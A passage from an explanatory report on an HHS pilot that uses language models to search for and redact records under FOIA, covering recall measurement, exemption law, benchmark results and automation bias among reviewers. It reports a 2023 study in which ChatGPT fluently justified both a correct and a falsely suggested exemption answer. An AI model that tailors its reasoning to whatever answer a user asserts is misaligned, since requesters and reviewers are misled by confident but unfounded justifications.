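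Agencies have been slow to follow. In a 2024 self-assessment that Baron and Wilczek cite, 18.6 percent of agencies reported using some form of AI for FOIA. They mostly described keyword searching, removing duplicates and automatically redacting items like phone numbers. Baron and Wilczek could not tell from agencies' annual reports how many use machine learning to find responsive records. They see no technological barrier to it, but think skepticism is justified about how quickly language models will supplement or replace the older methods.

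The comparison with lawsuits is imperfect because the opposing side in a lawsuit has lawyers who can negotiate over the method and demand evidence that it worked. A FOIA requester usually sees only the records the agency releases. An agency that uses the software without these checks would leave out much of what makes courts willing to trust it.

### Checking the discarded records

The main check is to have people read a random sample of the records the software discarded. Suppose a search collects 100,000 documents and the model discards 90,000. Reviewers read 1,000 of the discards, without seeing the model's scores, and find that 30 are relevant. That 3 percent rate implies that the model wrongly discarded about 2,700 documents.

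The model's recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found, depends on how many relevant documents it kept as well as on the 3 percent rate among its discards. If 8,100 of the 10,000 documents it kept are relevant, it found 8,100 out of 10,800, a recall of 75 percent. If only 3,300 are relevant, it found 3,300 out of 6,000, or 55 percent. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues likewise write in a special issue, the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), that a 3 percent rate among the discards can correspond to recall of 55, 75 or 95 percent. An agency that reports only the share of its discards that were relevant has therefore not shown what share of the relevant documents it missed.

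With 30 relevant documents in a sample of 1,000, the true rate is probably between about 2 and 4 percent. Recall in the example with 8,100 relevant documents kept could therefore be roughly 69 to 82 percent.

Relevant documents may have been missed even if the sample contains none. Ahmadia and colleagues give a rule of thumb that if a sample of *n* documents contains no relevant ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If a sample of 300 contains none, the rate could therefore still be about 1 percent, which would mean 900 missed documents among 90,000.

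This is a particular problem for FOIA because many requests seek only a few records. Suppose a requester wants a dozen emails and the model wrongly discards six. A random sample of 300 from the 90,000 discarded records would have only about a 2 percent chance of including any of the six. For such a request, staff would do better to check whether the software kept a few emails they already know are relevant, or to run a second search by a different method.

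Sampling discarded records can't reveal records that the search never collected, so staff have to check the search separately, for example by asking the employees involved whether anything is missing. HHS mentions neither kind of check in its overview and gives no recall figure for search or relevance.

### How well language models have done

The most detailed recent test is reported in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Redgrave, a US information law firm. They reran part of a finished case in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. They wrote instructions for the tool aiR for Review, refined them on two batches of 50 documents, and then ran the tool on 1,600 documents, mostly emails and attachments. Two attorneys who had led the original review split the 1,600 documents between them and decided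 which were actually responsive.

The attorneys judged 559 documents responsive. The tool marked 554 as responsive, 469 of them correctly, for a recall of 83.9 percent and a precision of 84.7 percent. The attorneys note that recall of 70 to 75 percent is widely considered acceptable for older machine-learning methods. The tool also labeled 368 documents borderline. Counting those as responsive raised recall to 96.2 percent but cut precision to 58.4 percent. For FOIA, this suggests sending borderline records to a person, which would recover most of the responsive records the tool missed but require more reading. The tool also failed to process 16 documents, nine of which were responsive, so a system that skips such failures without flagging them will lose records.

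The tool did much worse when the answer was not in the text. In a separate test, Keeling and colleagues had it sort documents by topic, and one topic covered only 2023. The tool could not use metadata, such as a file's date and author, and only 17 of the 93 documents it flagged for that topic were correct. It also did poorly with spreadsheets and forms, and could not detect whether a box was ticked.

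These tests used a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is several generations old. Newer models would probably interpret the text better, but they still can't use a date that the software doesn't give them. Since FOIA requests often specify a range of dates, staff should apply that limit with an ordinary filter before passing documents to the model. The Anata suite may not have this problem, because HHS's privacy assessment lists document metadata and information about the request among the data it processes. However, HHS does not say whether the language model receives that data.

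It is less clear that language models beat the older methods. In another Redgrave case study, aiR had recall of 87.7 percent and precision of 28.6 percent, compared with 64.4 and 39.2 percent for a review using Relativity's older machine learning. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) disputes that comparison. In the older process, human reviewers could reject documents the software had selected, while aiR's selections counted without human review. The two results also reflected different trade-offs between recall and precision, and the people involved had different ideas of which documents were responsive. When the paper treated both systems the same way, the difference in effectiveness almost disappeared.

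Newer models have produced similar recall on a related task, choosing research papers for a literature review. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) compared people and models on this task in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*. Two human workflows and two runs of GPT-5.4 each kept between 42 and 45 percent of the papers and found about 82 to 83 percent of the 316 known to be eligible. Google's Gemini 3.1 found 83.9 percent but kept 56.7 percent of the papers. True recall may be lower in every case, because the researchers could count only eligible papers that the original review had found. The researchers recommend using the models under human supervision and not letting them exclude papers on their own.

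None of these studies used FOIA requests, but they make it plausible that a language model could match a human first pass on ordinary emails while missing about one in six relevant records. That would be good enough for many lawsuits, though a requester looking for one particular email might reasonably want a more complete search.

### Irrelevant passages in relevant records

Staff can use the model's relevance scores to help decide which records are responsive, but not to withhold passages within a responsive record. In *American Immigration Lawyers Association v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2016), the lawyers' group had requested complaints about immigration judges. The agency released records but blacked out some passages as non-responsive. The appeals court in Washington ruled that it could not do this, because none of FOIA's nine exemptions covers a passage merely for being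 off the subject. Once an agency decides that a record is responsive, it must release everything in it that no exemption covers.

Many language-model tools divide long documents into passages and score each one for relevance. If one paragraph in 40 pages of meeting minutes discusses the drug a requester asked about, the software may score the other pages near zero. But staff still have to review all 40 pages for exemptions and release whatever is not exempt.

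The court did not define a "record", so agencies have some discretion over what counts as one. The following year, the Justice Department advised agencies that they could sometimes treat parts of a document as separate records, such as the individual messages in an email chain. If a chain of five emails is one record and one message is responsive, the agency releases all five, except for exempt material. If each message is its own record, the agency can leave out the other four. HHS has not said how the pilot system divides a chain, or whether staff make that decision before the software starts.

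## How the system proposes redactions

After staff decide which records are responsive, the software marks passages for possible removal and lists an exemption for each. HHS wrote in its July privacy assessment that the Anata suite uses language models and semantic analysis "rather than relying solely on" keywords and regular expressions, which are rules for matching text patterns. The word "solely" suggests that the suite still uses some pattern matching, which would be sensible because it takes little computing power and is predictable.

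### Patterns, name detectors and language models

A regular expression describes a pattern of characters. The usual one for Social Security numbers matches three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits. It runs almost instantly and always gives the same result, and anyone can read the rule to see why it marked something. But it misses a number typed without hyphens. A looser rule for any nine digits would catch that number but also mark nine-digit purchase order and grant numbers.

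Developers can make a rule more selective by making it check nearby words. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote a rule that marks a date only when it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth", so that the years someone held a job stay visible. They tested their rules on 100 invented resumes containing 900 personal details. The software also had each resume owner's name to search for. It caught 88.9 percent of the details. The 100 it missed were all names of people listed as references, such as "Greta Fontaine", because names have no fixed pattern and a rule can find only the ones it has been given.

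Patterns do much worse on messier text. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) tested several methods on intensive care nurses' notes in which realistic fakes had replaced the patients' real details. Patterns alone found 25.7 percent of the identifying details, while a language model alone found 95.6 percent.

Name detectors, a middle option between patterns and language models, are smaller models that label words as people, places or organizations. When Yashwant and colleagues added one, their software caught all 900 details in a test of 100 resumes, but the test was easy because the resumes drew on only five reference names. The detector also mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person until the researchers told the software to ignore it.

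Burkin's tool splits each note into pieces of 2,000 characters that overlap by 200, so that a name cut off at the edge of one piece appears whole in the next. It gives a language model written instructions to list every identifying detail and its type, then searches the original note for each item and discards any that the model invented or reworded. The tool makes the redactions itself, so the model never rewrites the note.

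That last precaution matters for FOIA because the agency has to release the record as its author wrote it. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* uses the opposite design, in which a model writes a new copy of the note without the personal details. The best model left a name in only four of 3,000 emergency notes, but the study also had to measure how much of the other text it had changed. A FOIA office should avoid that design even if the changes are small.

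### Guidance, case requirements and reasons

HHS says the pilot system refers to agency guidance and "case-specific requirements" but does not explain how. The software probably looks up the relevant guidance and adds it to the model's instructions, along with the passage under review. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a model follows redaction rules written in ordinary language and explains each decision as it goes.

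Agency staff can change written rules without retraining the model. The rules can also keep the model from relying on outdated law. Its training text probably includes decades of court opinions, some of which the Supreme Court has since overruled.

HHS does not list the case-specific requirements either. They could include the requester's identity, a court order, or an agreement to leave out employees' phone numbers. The model needs details like these because the same sentence can be exempt in one request and releasable in another.

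The system's reasons for its decisions are useful if they point a reviewer to something checkable, such as the line that identifies a person as a patient, but they are poor evidence that a decision is right. *Using ChatGPT for the FOIA Exemption 5 Deliberative Process Privilege* (Baron, Rollings and Oard, 2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5 on two policy options from a Clinton White House memo on compensating uranium miners. Both were exempt as internal deliberation, but ChatGPT called only one exempt. When the researchers told it that both were exempt, it wrote a coherent legal justification. It also justified the opposite answer, citing a Supreme Court case, when they told it falsely that both were merely factual.

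Current models are much better and would probably get the original question right. But they can still defend a wrong answer fluently, so a reviewer has to check the stated reason against the record and the law.

### Exemption 6: personal privacy

The Department of Justice sets out a four-step test for Exemption 6 in its guide to FOIA:

1. Is the information in a personnel, medical or similar file? The Supreme Court reads "similar" broadly, to cover any information that applies to a particular person.
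2. Does that person have a substantial privacy interest in it?
3. Is there a public interest in release, meaning that the information would show how the agency does its job?
4. If both interests exist, which is stronger?

If there is no substantial privacy interest, the agency must release the information unless another exemption applies. If there is a privacy interest but no public interest, the agency can withhold the information. The federal appeals court in Washington has said that even a modest privacy interest is enough in that case.

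A model can handle much of the first two steps from the text, but it needs more than a list of sensitive words. In a 1983 case about a list of drugs that the Navy ordered for a large group, the same court required more than a "mere possibility" that release would reveal a particular person's condition. A model that marks every drug name would misapply that standard. A rule that blacks out whole email addresses would also redact too much. A federal appeals court in California held in 2022 that an agency could not use Exemption 6 to withhold the part after the @ sign, because everyone in the office shares it.

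The third step is harder. A patient's name usually reveals nothing about how HHS works, but the name of an official who ignored a safety warning might reveal a great deal. The evidence that the official ignored it may be in another record or in a newspaper. The requester's identity also matters, because HHS cannot use Exemption 6 to withhold information about requesters from themselves. If a woman asks for her own complaint file and the model's input doesn't identify her as the requester, the model will suggest blacking out her name on every page.

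### Exemption 4: confidential business information

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, but it covers a company's other commercial or financial information only if it is "privileged or confidential". For decades, to call information confidential, an agency usually had to show that release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each store had taken in food stamps. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* notes that the decision overturned more than 40 years of precedent.

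The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. The first question in the Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide* is therefore whether the company customarily keeps the information private.

Whether information is confidential often depends on facts outside the document. A company may stamp "confidential" on a price that it also prints in its catalog. According to Inside Government Contracts' *DOJ Issues New Guidance for Treatment of Confidential Information* (2019), the government's assurance that it will keep information private can appear on the agency's website or in its regulations, or staff can infer it from how the government treats similar information. An agency can also notify companies that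 it will not keep the information private.

A model can recognize a price, a recipe or a manufacturing temperature and suggest Exemption 4. To justify the redaction, it would need the notice the company received and some evidence of how the company treats the information. HHS could supply its own notices as guidance, but would probably have to ask the company for that evidence.

### Exemption 5: internal deliberation

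Exemption 5 covers several legal privileges. Researchers have mostly tested software on the deliberative process privilege, which protects frank advice inside the government. To qualify, material must be internal or shared between agencies, must have been written before the agency decision it was meant to inform (*predecisional*), and must give opinions, recommendations or options (*deliberative*).

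Wording helps a model identify deliberative sentences. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026), Larooij and Graus examined the sentences their model had classified correctly under all eight sets of instructions. First-person words such as "I" or "we" appeared in 85 percent of the deliberative sentences and 35 percent of the others. Verbs such as "could" and "should" appeared in 75 percent and 17 percent, respectively.

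Those clues can't show when the agency made its decision. "We should recall the product" is advice if the agency is still deciding, but it may explain a settled policy if the agency has already ordered the recall. An official may also have adopted a staff memo as the agency's reasoning, which normally ends the protection. The privilege also doesn't cover records created at least 25 years before the request.

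Facts are usually outside the privilege, though Baron and colleagues note an exception for facts that reflect an exercise of judgment. For example, a table of every reported side effect is factual, but if an analyst picks the six most worrying cases out of 900 to persuade the director, the selection may reveal advice. A model given only those six cases cannot determine how they were chosen.

### Separable parts and foreseeable harm

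Because the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, staff may have to black out one sentence of a memo, or half a sentence, and leave the rest. They can withhold facts along with advice only if the two are too intertwined to separate.

Software trained to judge whole paragraphs is likely to remove too much. In the original Clinton White House test collection, the researchers labeled a paragraph exempt if anything in it was exempt. A model trained on those labels could score well on the test by blacking out whole paragraphs, even when they contain facts the law requires the agency to release. A later version of the collection labels individual sentences, which is closer to how reviewers should work.

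If a dispute reaches court, an agency often has to produce a *Vaughn index*, a list that describes each withholding and explains why an exemption covers it. *AI Meets FOIA Law* proposes that an AI system produce this index and always redact a copy, leaving the original record unchanged.

The foreseeable-harm duty is harder to automate. The American Society of Access Professionals' *Foreseeable Harm* (2023), a set of training slides for FOIA staff, traces the idea to a 1993 memo in which the Justice Department stopped defending agencies that had only a technical reason to withhold. The harm test does not apply to Exemption 3 or where another law prohibits release, and the Trade Secrets Act may prohibit releasing much of the information under Exemption 4. The test therefore tends to matter most under Exemption 5.

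In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), the appeals court in Washington rejected general claims that releasing records would discourage officials from speaking frankly. The American Society of Access Professionals' *Exemption 5* (2023) quotes the court as requiring a "focused and concrete demonstration" of how releasing the type of material at issue would impede the agency's deliberations in the specific context.

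A language model can easily write that releasing a memo "would chill candid discussion", but that claim would probably fail the court's test because it would fit almost any memo. A better justification depends on facts such as whether the agency is still debating the issue, whether it has already published the same advice, and whether it expects to face a similar decision soon. Some of these facts are in other files, and some are known only to the people involved. The model could help by listing questions for staff to ask those people.

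### An invented example

The people, company and events in this memo are invented. Suppose an analyst at a clinic run by HHS writes to the deputy director on March 3, 2026:

> Maria Ellison, a 54-year-old patient, had a seizure on February 9 while connected to a Corvane infusion pump. Her Social Security number is 000-12-3456. The clinic uses 41 of these pumps. Corvane has offered replacements at $1,840 each under order 204518837. I recommend that we stop using the pumps until Corvane explains the fault.

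A simple rule marks any nine digits, with or without hyphens, for redaction. The table compares the rule's redactions with those a language model might suggest and those the law allows.

| Passage | Nine-digit rule | Language model | What HHS may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Ellison | No mark | Exemption 6 | The name, unless she is the requester |
| 54-year-old; February 9 | No mark | Perhaps Exemption 6 | These details, if they could identify her |
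| 000-12-3456 | Marks it | Exemption 6 | The number, unless she is the requester |
| 41 of these pumps | No mark | Perhaps Exemption 5, as support for the advice | Nothing |
| $1,840 | No mark | Exemption 4 | The price, if it is confidential |
| 204518837 | Marks it | No mark | Nothing |
| I recommend that we stop using the pumps... | No mark | Exemption 5 | The advice, if it is predecisional and HHS can identify a specific harm |

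The rule proposes two redactions, one of them wrong, and misses the patient's name. The language model does better, but it might withhold the number of pumps, which HHS should release because it is a plain fact. HHS should also release the statement that a patient had a seizure while connected to the pump. The statement shows what the agency knew about a possibly dangerous device, and in a large clinic it would not identify the patient once her name, her age and the date are removed. In a small town where everyone heard about the seizure, removing her name might not be enough.

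Whether HHS can withhold the price and the recommendation depends on information outside the memo. If Corvane lists the pump at $1,840 on its website, the price is not confidential. If the deputy director ordered the clinic to stop using the pumps on March 10 and cited the memo as the reason, HHS would probably have to release the recommendation. If the deputy director is still deciding, HHS might be able to show that release would cause a concrete harm, such as revealing its negotiating position to Corvane. The memo's text is the same in each case, so a model would need the later correspondence to distinguish the cases.

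### How well software finds personal information

Language models have a clear advantage over older tools when a document contains many kinds of personal information. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages, containing 51 types of personal detail. It gave each detail a sensitivity level, and the highest level included health information, religion, criminal records and dates of birth.

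Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used tool that combines pattern matching with a name detector, found 7 percent of those most sensitive details. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 74 percent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77 percent. For partial details, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a Social Security number, Presidio found 2 percent, GPT-4.1 found 78 percent and Claude found 84 percent.

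Presidio was also one of the tools that caught every detail in the resume test, for which Yashwant and colleagues had added rules written for resumes. A tool's score therefore depends heavily on the test, so HHS would need to measure the pilot system on the agency's own records. In *REDACT*, even the better language model missed nearly a quarter of the most sensitive details, though stronger models have come out since.

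Scores on ordinary hospital records are higher. According to *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, Microsoft's specialized Azure service had a recall of 95.0 percent and a precision of 92.8 percent on records from a single center. It did better overall than GPT-4, the best general-purpose language model in that test. A specialized tool may still be better for common details such as names and dates.

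These medical tests measure a simpler task than applying Exemption 6, because they don't involve weighing the public interest in release. Burkin, for example, counted a detail as correctly marked if it was on the list of identifiers that US health privacy rules require removing before patient records are shared.

People often disagree about what to redact when the answer depends on context. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) labeled 200 documents, separating details that anyone should remove, such as a password, from details that are sensitive only in some settings. When 85 people redacted excerpts from some of the documents, they removed 89.4 percent of the details that anyone should remove but 47.7 percent of the context-dependent ones. Some people removed nearly all of the context-dependent details and others almost none.

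The researchers scored each redacted document from 0 to 1, giving credit for removing clearly sensitive details and deducting points for removing harmless text or marking boundaries imprecisely. The best language models averaged 0.71 on all 200 documents. On the 48 documents that the participants also redacted, those models averaged 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the participants' combined choices. The participants lost points mainly by removing too much. This suggests that a model can match untrained people at general redaction, but the participants were not FOIA officers and had no statute to apply.

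A redacted document can still reveal protected information if someone can infer it from the remaining text. *RedacBench* (2026) tests for this using 514 texts and 187 written security policies. In a FOIA release, the remaining details might identify a patient in a small town even after the tool removes her name, and measuring only whether her name was removed would count that redaction as a success.

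### How well software recognizes deliberation

Software for Exemption 5 predates the current language models. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, published in 2020, introduced the first public test collection for the deliberative process privilege, made from Clinton White House documents. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, built a prototype called the *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Assistant*, which looked for deliberative language under Exemption 5, personal information under Exemption 6 and amounts of money under Exemption 4. MITRE said these three exemptions accounted for more than 37 percent of all FOIA redactions. As in the HHS pilot, analysts could accept or reject each suggestion.

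That generation of tools can easily find dollar amounts, but a dollar sign doesn't show whether a company keeps the amount secret, and many trade secrets involve no dollar amount.

In 2023, Baron and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 1,719 paragraphs, and it did worse than an older classifier trained on the same collection. ChatGPT's best result was a recall of 65.4 percent and a precision of 52.8 percent, compared with 68.9 and 72.0 percent for the classifier. Adding context such as a memo's sender, recipient and subject to a prompt that asked for an explanation raised ChatGPT's recall from 44.1 to 60.5 percent and also improved its precision. An agency should therefore give the model at least the header of each record, which would add almost nothing to the cost.

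Larooij and Graus ran the most recent of these tests on 4,502 sentences from the Clinton documents, of which 1,291 were deliberative. They compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on an agency's own computers, and with published results for BERT, an older kind of language model that earlier researchers had trained for the task. The last two columns below are rounded figures calculated from the recall and precision.

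| Method | Recall | Precision | Deliberative sentences missed | Other sentences marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on similar sentences | 71.0% | 73.0% | 370 | 340 |
| Qwen, simple question | 45.8% | 70.8% | 700 | 240 |
| Qwen, with examples and step-by-step reasoning | 80.0% | 54.2% | 260 | 870 |
| Qwen, with other copies checking the answer | 40.0% | 76.9% | 770 | 160 |
| Gemini, simple question | 80.8% | 55.4% | 250 | 840 |

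The best language-model settings missed about 110 to 130 fewer sentences than BERT but wrongly marked about 500 more. Nearly half of their marks were wrong. That error rate may be tolerable if a person checks every mark carefully, but it would be unacceptable in an automatic system.

The comparison somewhat favors BERT, because its training and test sentences could come from the same official's files. On the hardest batch of documents, BERT's recall fell to 57 percent, compared with 75 percent for Qwen's best setting and 83 percent for Gemini's. HHS handles requests about many offices that write differently, so steady performance on unfamiliar files may justify some loss of precision.

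The test was also simpler than real FOIA work. The models saw one sentence at a time, and a sentence was labeled deliberative only if it would be deliberative in any context. The test did not cover whether a decision had already been made or whether release would cause foreseeable harm. A stronger model that can read the whole file would probably do better, but no published test has measured by how much.

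### Why a cautious model removes too much

A model's estimates are uncertain for many passages, so someone has to choose how likely an exemption must be before the software suggests a redaction. Suppose an agency considers a missed redaction nine times as harmful as an unnecessary one. If a passage has a 10 percent chance of being exempt, releasing it and redacting it have the same expected harm, because releasing it carries a 10 percent chance of a harm of nine and redacting it carries a 90 percent chance of a harm of one. The agency would therefore set the software to mark anything above 10 percent. If the model's estimates are accurate, about nine out of ten marks just above that threshold will be wrong.

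Burkin tested a version of the tool that marked anything found by its language model, patterns or name detector. On nursing notes with 889 identifying details, it missed 10, for a recall of 98.9 percent, but its precision was only 54.3 percent. Without the name detector, it missed 31 details and its precision rose to 83.2 percent. If each correct mark covers one detail, adding the name detector caught 21 more details but raised the number of wrong marks from about 170 to about 740.

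The wrong marks were mostly short. The cautious version removed only 0.57 percent of the text that should have stayed, compared with 0.15 percent for the other version. In a patient's file, the extra removals are probably worth accepting. But under Exemption 5, a wrong mark can cover a whole sentence, which may be the one that explains why the agency acted.

Having a model check its own work does not reliably solve this. When Burkin asked the model to review the details it had found, it discarded about a quarter of the real ones, and precision rose by only 3.3 points. Larooij and Graus similarly found that Qwen's recall fell when other copies of the model reviewed its answers, though Gemini's barely changed. Burkin got good results from a narrower check, in which the language model could reject only the name detector's marks, and not places or organizations. That check raised precision by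 11.9 points and lost two real details out of 844.

Researchers often evaluate redaction models in ways that favor redacting too much over too little. Larooij and Graus, for example, judged their models mainly by recall and by a score that weights recall more than precision, because they consider a missed redaction worse than an unnecessary one. That preference is reasonable for Social Security numbers, but for internal advice it conflicts with Justice Department guidance, which Government Executive (2023) quotes as saying that "in case of doubt, openness should prevail."

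The agency could resolve much of this conflict by using different settings for different exemptions. It could mark anything that might be a Social Security number or a patient's name, but mark advice under Exemption 5 only when the model is fairly sure and can point to evidence that the decision was still open. HHS has not said whether the pilot system allows this, or how it set the balance. It gives only one specific result about redaction errors, which concerns missed redactions. Reviewers found no names, addresses or identifying numbers left visible in the pages they checked.

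## Human review and the release of records

HHS writes in the overview that the software makes the first level of review more efficient, which gives analysts time for "nuanced judgement calls" at the second level. HHS does not say how much of the first-level review the software does, but its examples, in which the software processes thousands of pages in hours, suggest that the software does most of it.

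### Who reviews the suggestions

In its July privacy assessment, HHS describes two groups who work on the redactions. "Legal reviewers", who must pass the department's clearance and onboarding, evaluate the software's suggestions. They accept, edit or add redactions and prepare the records "for HHS review or release processing". HHS personnel oversee the work, review redactions and decide what to release. HHS says Anata does not release records or make final disclosure decisions.

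The phrase "for HHS review" is another sign that some of the legal reviewers are contractors, since the wording would be odd if they were all HHS employees. The overview similarly states that "records submitted for HHS review" met an accuracy standard. If contractors check the software's proposals and HHS analysts then check the result, two people review each record, which is a stronger check than one, but the analysts would receive pages that already look finished.

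HHS promises that people approve every suggestion, but it is unclear what HHS counts as approval. It reports its result on visible names only for "the pages manually reviewed", which suggests that people did not read every page in that test. This could be consistent with the promise, because redactions don't need approval in a test whose records HHS is not releasing. It could also mean that an analyst can approve a whole batch at once. HHS could probably use the suite's logs to check whether analysts opened the records they approved.

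### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have reason to doubt it, a habit known as automation bias. Yildirim notes that they may assume the system has information they lack.

In an early experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. The gauges were always right. Some students also had a computer aid, reliable but not perfect, that alerted them when something needed a response. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. Students with the aid also often followed its wrong recommendations, even though the gauges contradicted them.

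Advice from a language model can have a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with recommendations from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI. For half of them, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9 percent for the others.

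Experience seems to give reviewers only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to about 46 percent. HHS is relying on its analysts' expertise at the second level, but it dismissed much of its FOIA staff in 2025.

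None of these people were reviewing records for release. FOIA analysts may be more skeptical than radiologists, and they may also have less time for each decision.

### Missing redactions are harder to catch

To check a proposed redaction, an analyst reads the marked passage and decides whether the exemption applies. To find a redaction the software missed, the analyst has to read all the unmarked text, which is nearly everything on most pages.

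HHS's promise that people approve all suggestions therefore mainly protects against over-redaction. It protects against missed redactions only if analysts also read the unmarked text. HHS seems to intend this, because it writes in the privacy assessment that reviewers must evaluate the full content of their assigned records. But the flight experiment suggests that people do this kind of searching worse when a machine has already done it.

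Individual analysts also have a reason to lean toward withholding, because they may be blamed for exposing a patient but will probably never hear about leaving an unnecessary redaction in place. David Cuillier, a FOIA expert at the University of Florida, told the Washington Post that AI could give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy", according to Yildirim.

Despite automation bias, a person with software can do better than a person alone. Suppose a batch of records has 1,000 passages that HHS should withhold, and a reviewer working alone would find 900. The software finds 950, and the reviewer, now less alert, notices only 15 of the 50 it missed. An alert reviewer would have caught more, but the agency still exposes only 35 protected passages instead of 100.

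The requester, however, could be worse off with the software. Suppose the reviewer alone would wrongly black out 50 passages, while the software wrongly marks 400 and the reviewer removes 250 of those marks. The requester then loses 150 passages instead of 50. If HHS checked only for names left visible, it would see the improvement for patients but miss the loss for requesters.

### Whether reasons and logs make review better

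A person redacting records alone with a black marker leaves no written reasons or log. The pilot system's reasons and the Anata suite's logs could make the review more careful than unaided work, and there is some evidence from other settings that they would.

The logs could help by making reviewers answerable for their decisions. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. For this to work at HHS, supervisors would have to examine the logs and reviewers would have to know it. If supervisors mainly count pages per hour, accountability could push reviewers to approve faster.

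An AI's explanation helps when it makes the suggestion easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much less work than solving the maze.

By that logic, the system's reasons should be most useful for privacy redactions, which an analyst can often confirm from the page in seconds. A busy analyst is more likely to accept a reason under Exemption 5 unchecked, because checking it may mean searching other files. The reasons also don't help the analyst find passages the software missed, since they accompany only the redactions it made.

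HHS could test its reviewers by secretly removing a few correct redactions and adding a few wrong ones before the second-level review, then counting how many of these errors the analysts catch. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, with software that projects fake weapons onto X-ray images of bags. HHS could also have analysts mark some pages before they see the software's suggestions, then compare their marks with the suggestions. HHS mentions neither test in the overview.

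### From approval to release

Several steps remain after an analyst approves the redactions, and software can speed up only some of them.

A 1987 executive order and the department's FOIA regulations generally require HHS to notify a company and give it a chance to object before releasing records that may contain its confidential information. If HHS decides to release the information anyway, it has to explain why in writing and give the company time to sue to stop the release, which is called a reverse-FOIA case. The company's reply may supply the evidence of confidentiality that a language model lacks. But if neither the software nor the reviewer flags a price as possibly confidential under Exemption 4, HHS may never notify the company, and the company could lose its chance to object.

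HHS may also need to consult other agencies. If a CDC email discusses the State Department's negotiations with a foreign government, HHS would normally ask the State Department before deciding what to release. If another agency wrote a record, HHS might refer the record to that agency. Either step can take weeks, however fast the software is.

HHS then has to remove the redacted text permanently. A black rectangle drawn over a sentence hides it on the screen but can leave the words in the file. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document with this flaw, and reporters recovered the hidden passages by copying and pasting them. Reliable software deletes the characters, the searchable text that a scanner may have added behind the image, and other data such as comments, tracked changes and hidden spreadsheet columns.

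HHS does not describe how the Anata suite removes redacted text. The suite logs the redacted words, so HHS could easily test whether they were removed by extracting all the text from each finished file and checking whether those words still appear where they should be redacted.

Finally, HHS writes to the requester. When it withholds something, it has to give its reasons, explain how to appeal, and offer help from its own FOIA liaison and from the Office of Government Information Services, a mediator at the National Archives. FOIA also requires the letter to give the name and title or position of each person responsible for a denial. So a named official is responsible for a redaction even if software proposed it, though the statute does not require the letter to mention the software.

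### Posting on the Radical Transparency website

HHS may then add the records to the tens of thousands it has put on its Radical Transparency website. An older Radical Transparency section on the department's main website links to five subjects: vaccine advisers' conflicts of interest, antisemitism on college campuses, wasteful spending, food ingredient safety, and chemical contaminants.

HHS does not say in the overview that the pilot system processed any of the posted records. It describes the system's help with the website in the future tense, so the pilot may have contributed little or nothing to the launch. To judge the system from the website, readers would need to know which records it processed, which HHS could show with a label on each record.

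HHS says it wants to release records "rapidly and proactively", which in some cases means before anyone asks for them. This saves requesters time but makes a missed redaction more harmful. HHS can ask a single requester to delete a patient's name it sent by mistake, but if the name is on a public, searchable website, strangers can find and copy it before HHS notices.

Proactive release also affects how readers can challenge excessive redactions. FOIA gives appeal rights to people who made a request, so a reader who objects to a redaction in a record that HHS posted on its own initiative would normally have to request the full version first and then appeal the response.

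### How a requester can contest a redaction

A requester who disputes a decision first appeals within the department. The appeal is more useful if the official deciding it reads the original record without the software's marks, because an official who starts from the same markup and stated reasons could easily accept them again. HHS has not said whether the pilot system has a role in appeals.

If the appeal fails and the requester sues, HHS will often have to produce a Vaughn index, which connects each claim of exemption to a specific part of a document. The index is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), in which Robert Vaughn, a law professor, sought government evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to accept general claims that the documents were exempt and required a detailed justification along with the index. A judge who still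 has doubts can read the records in private.

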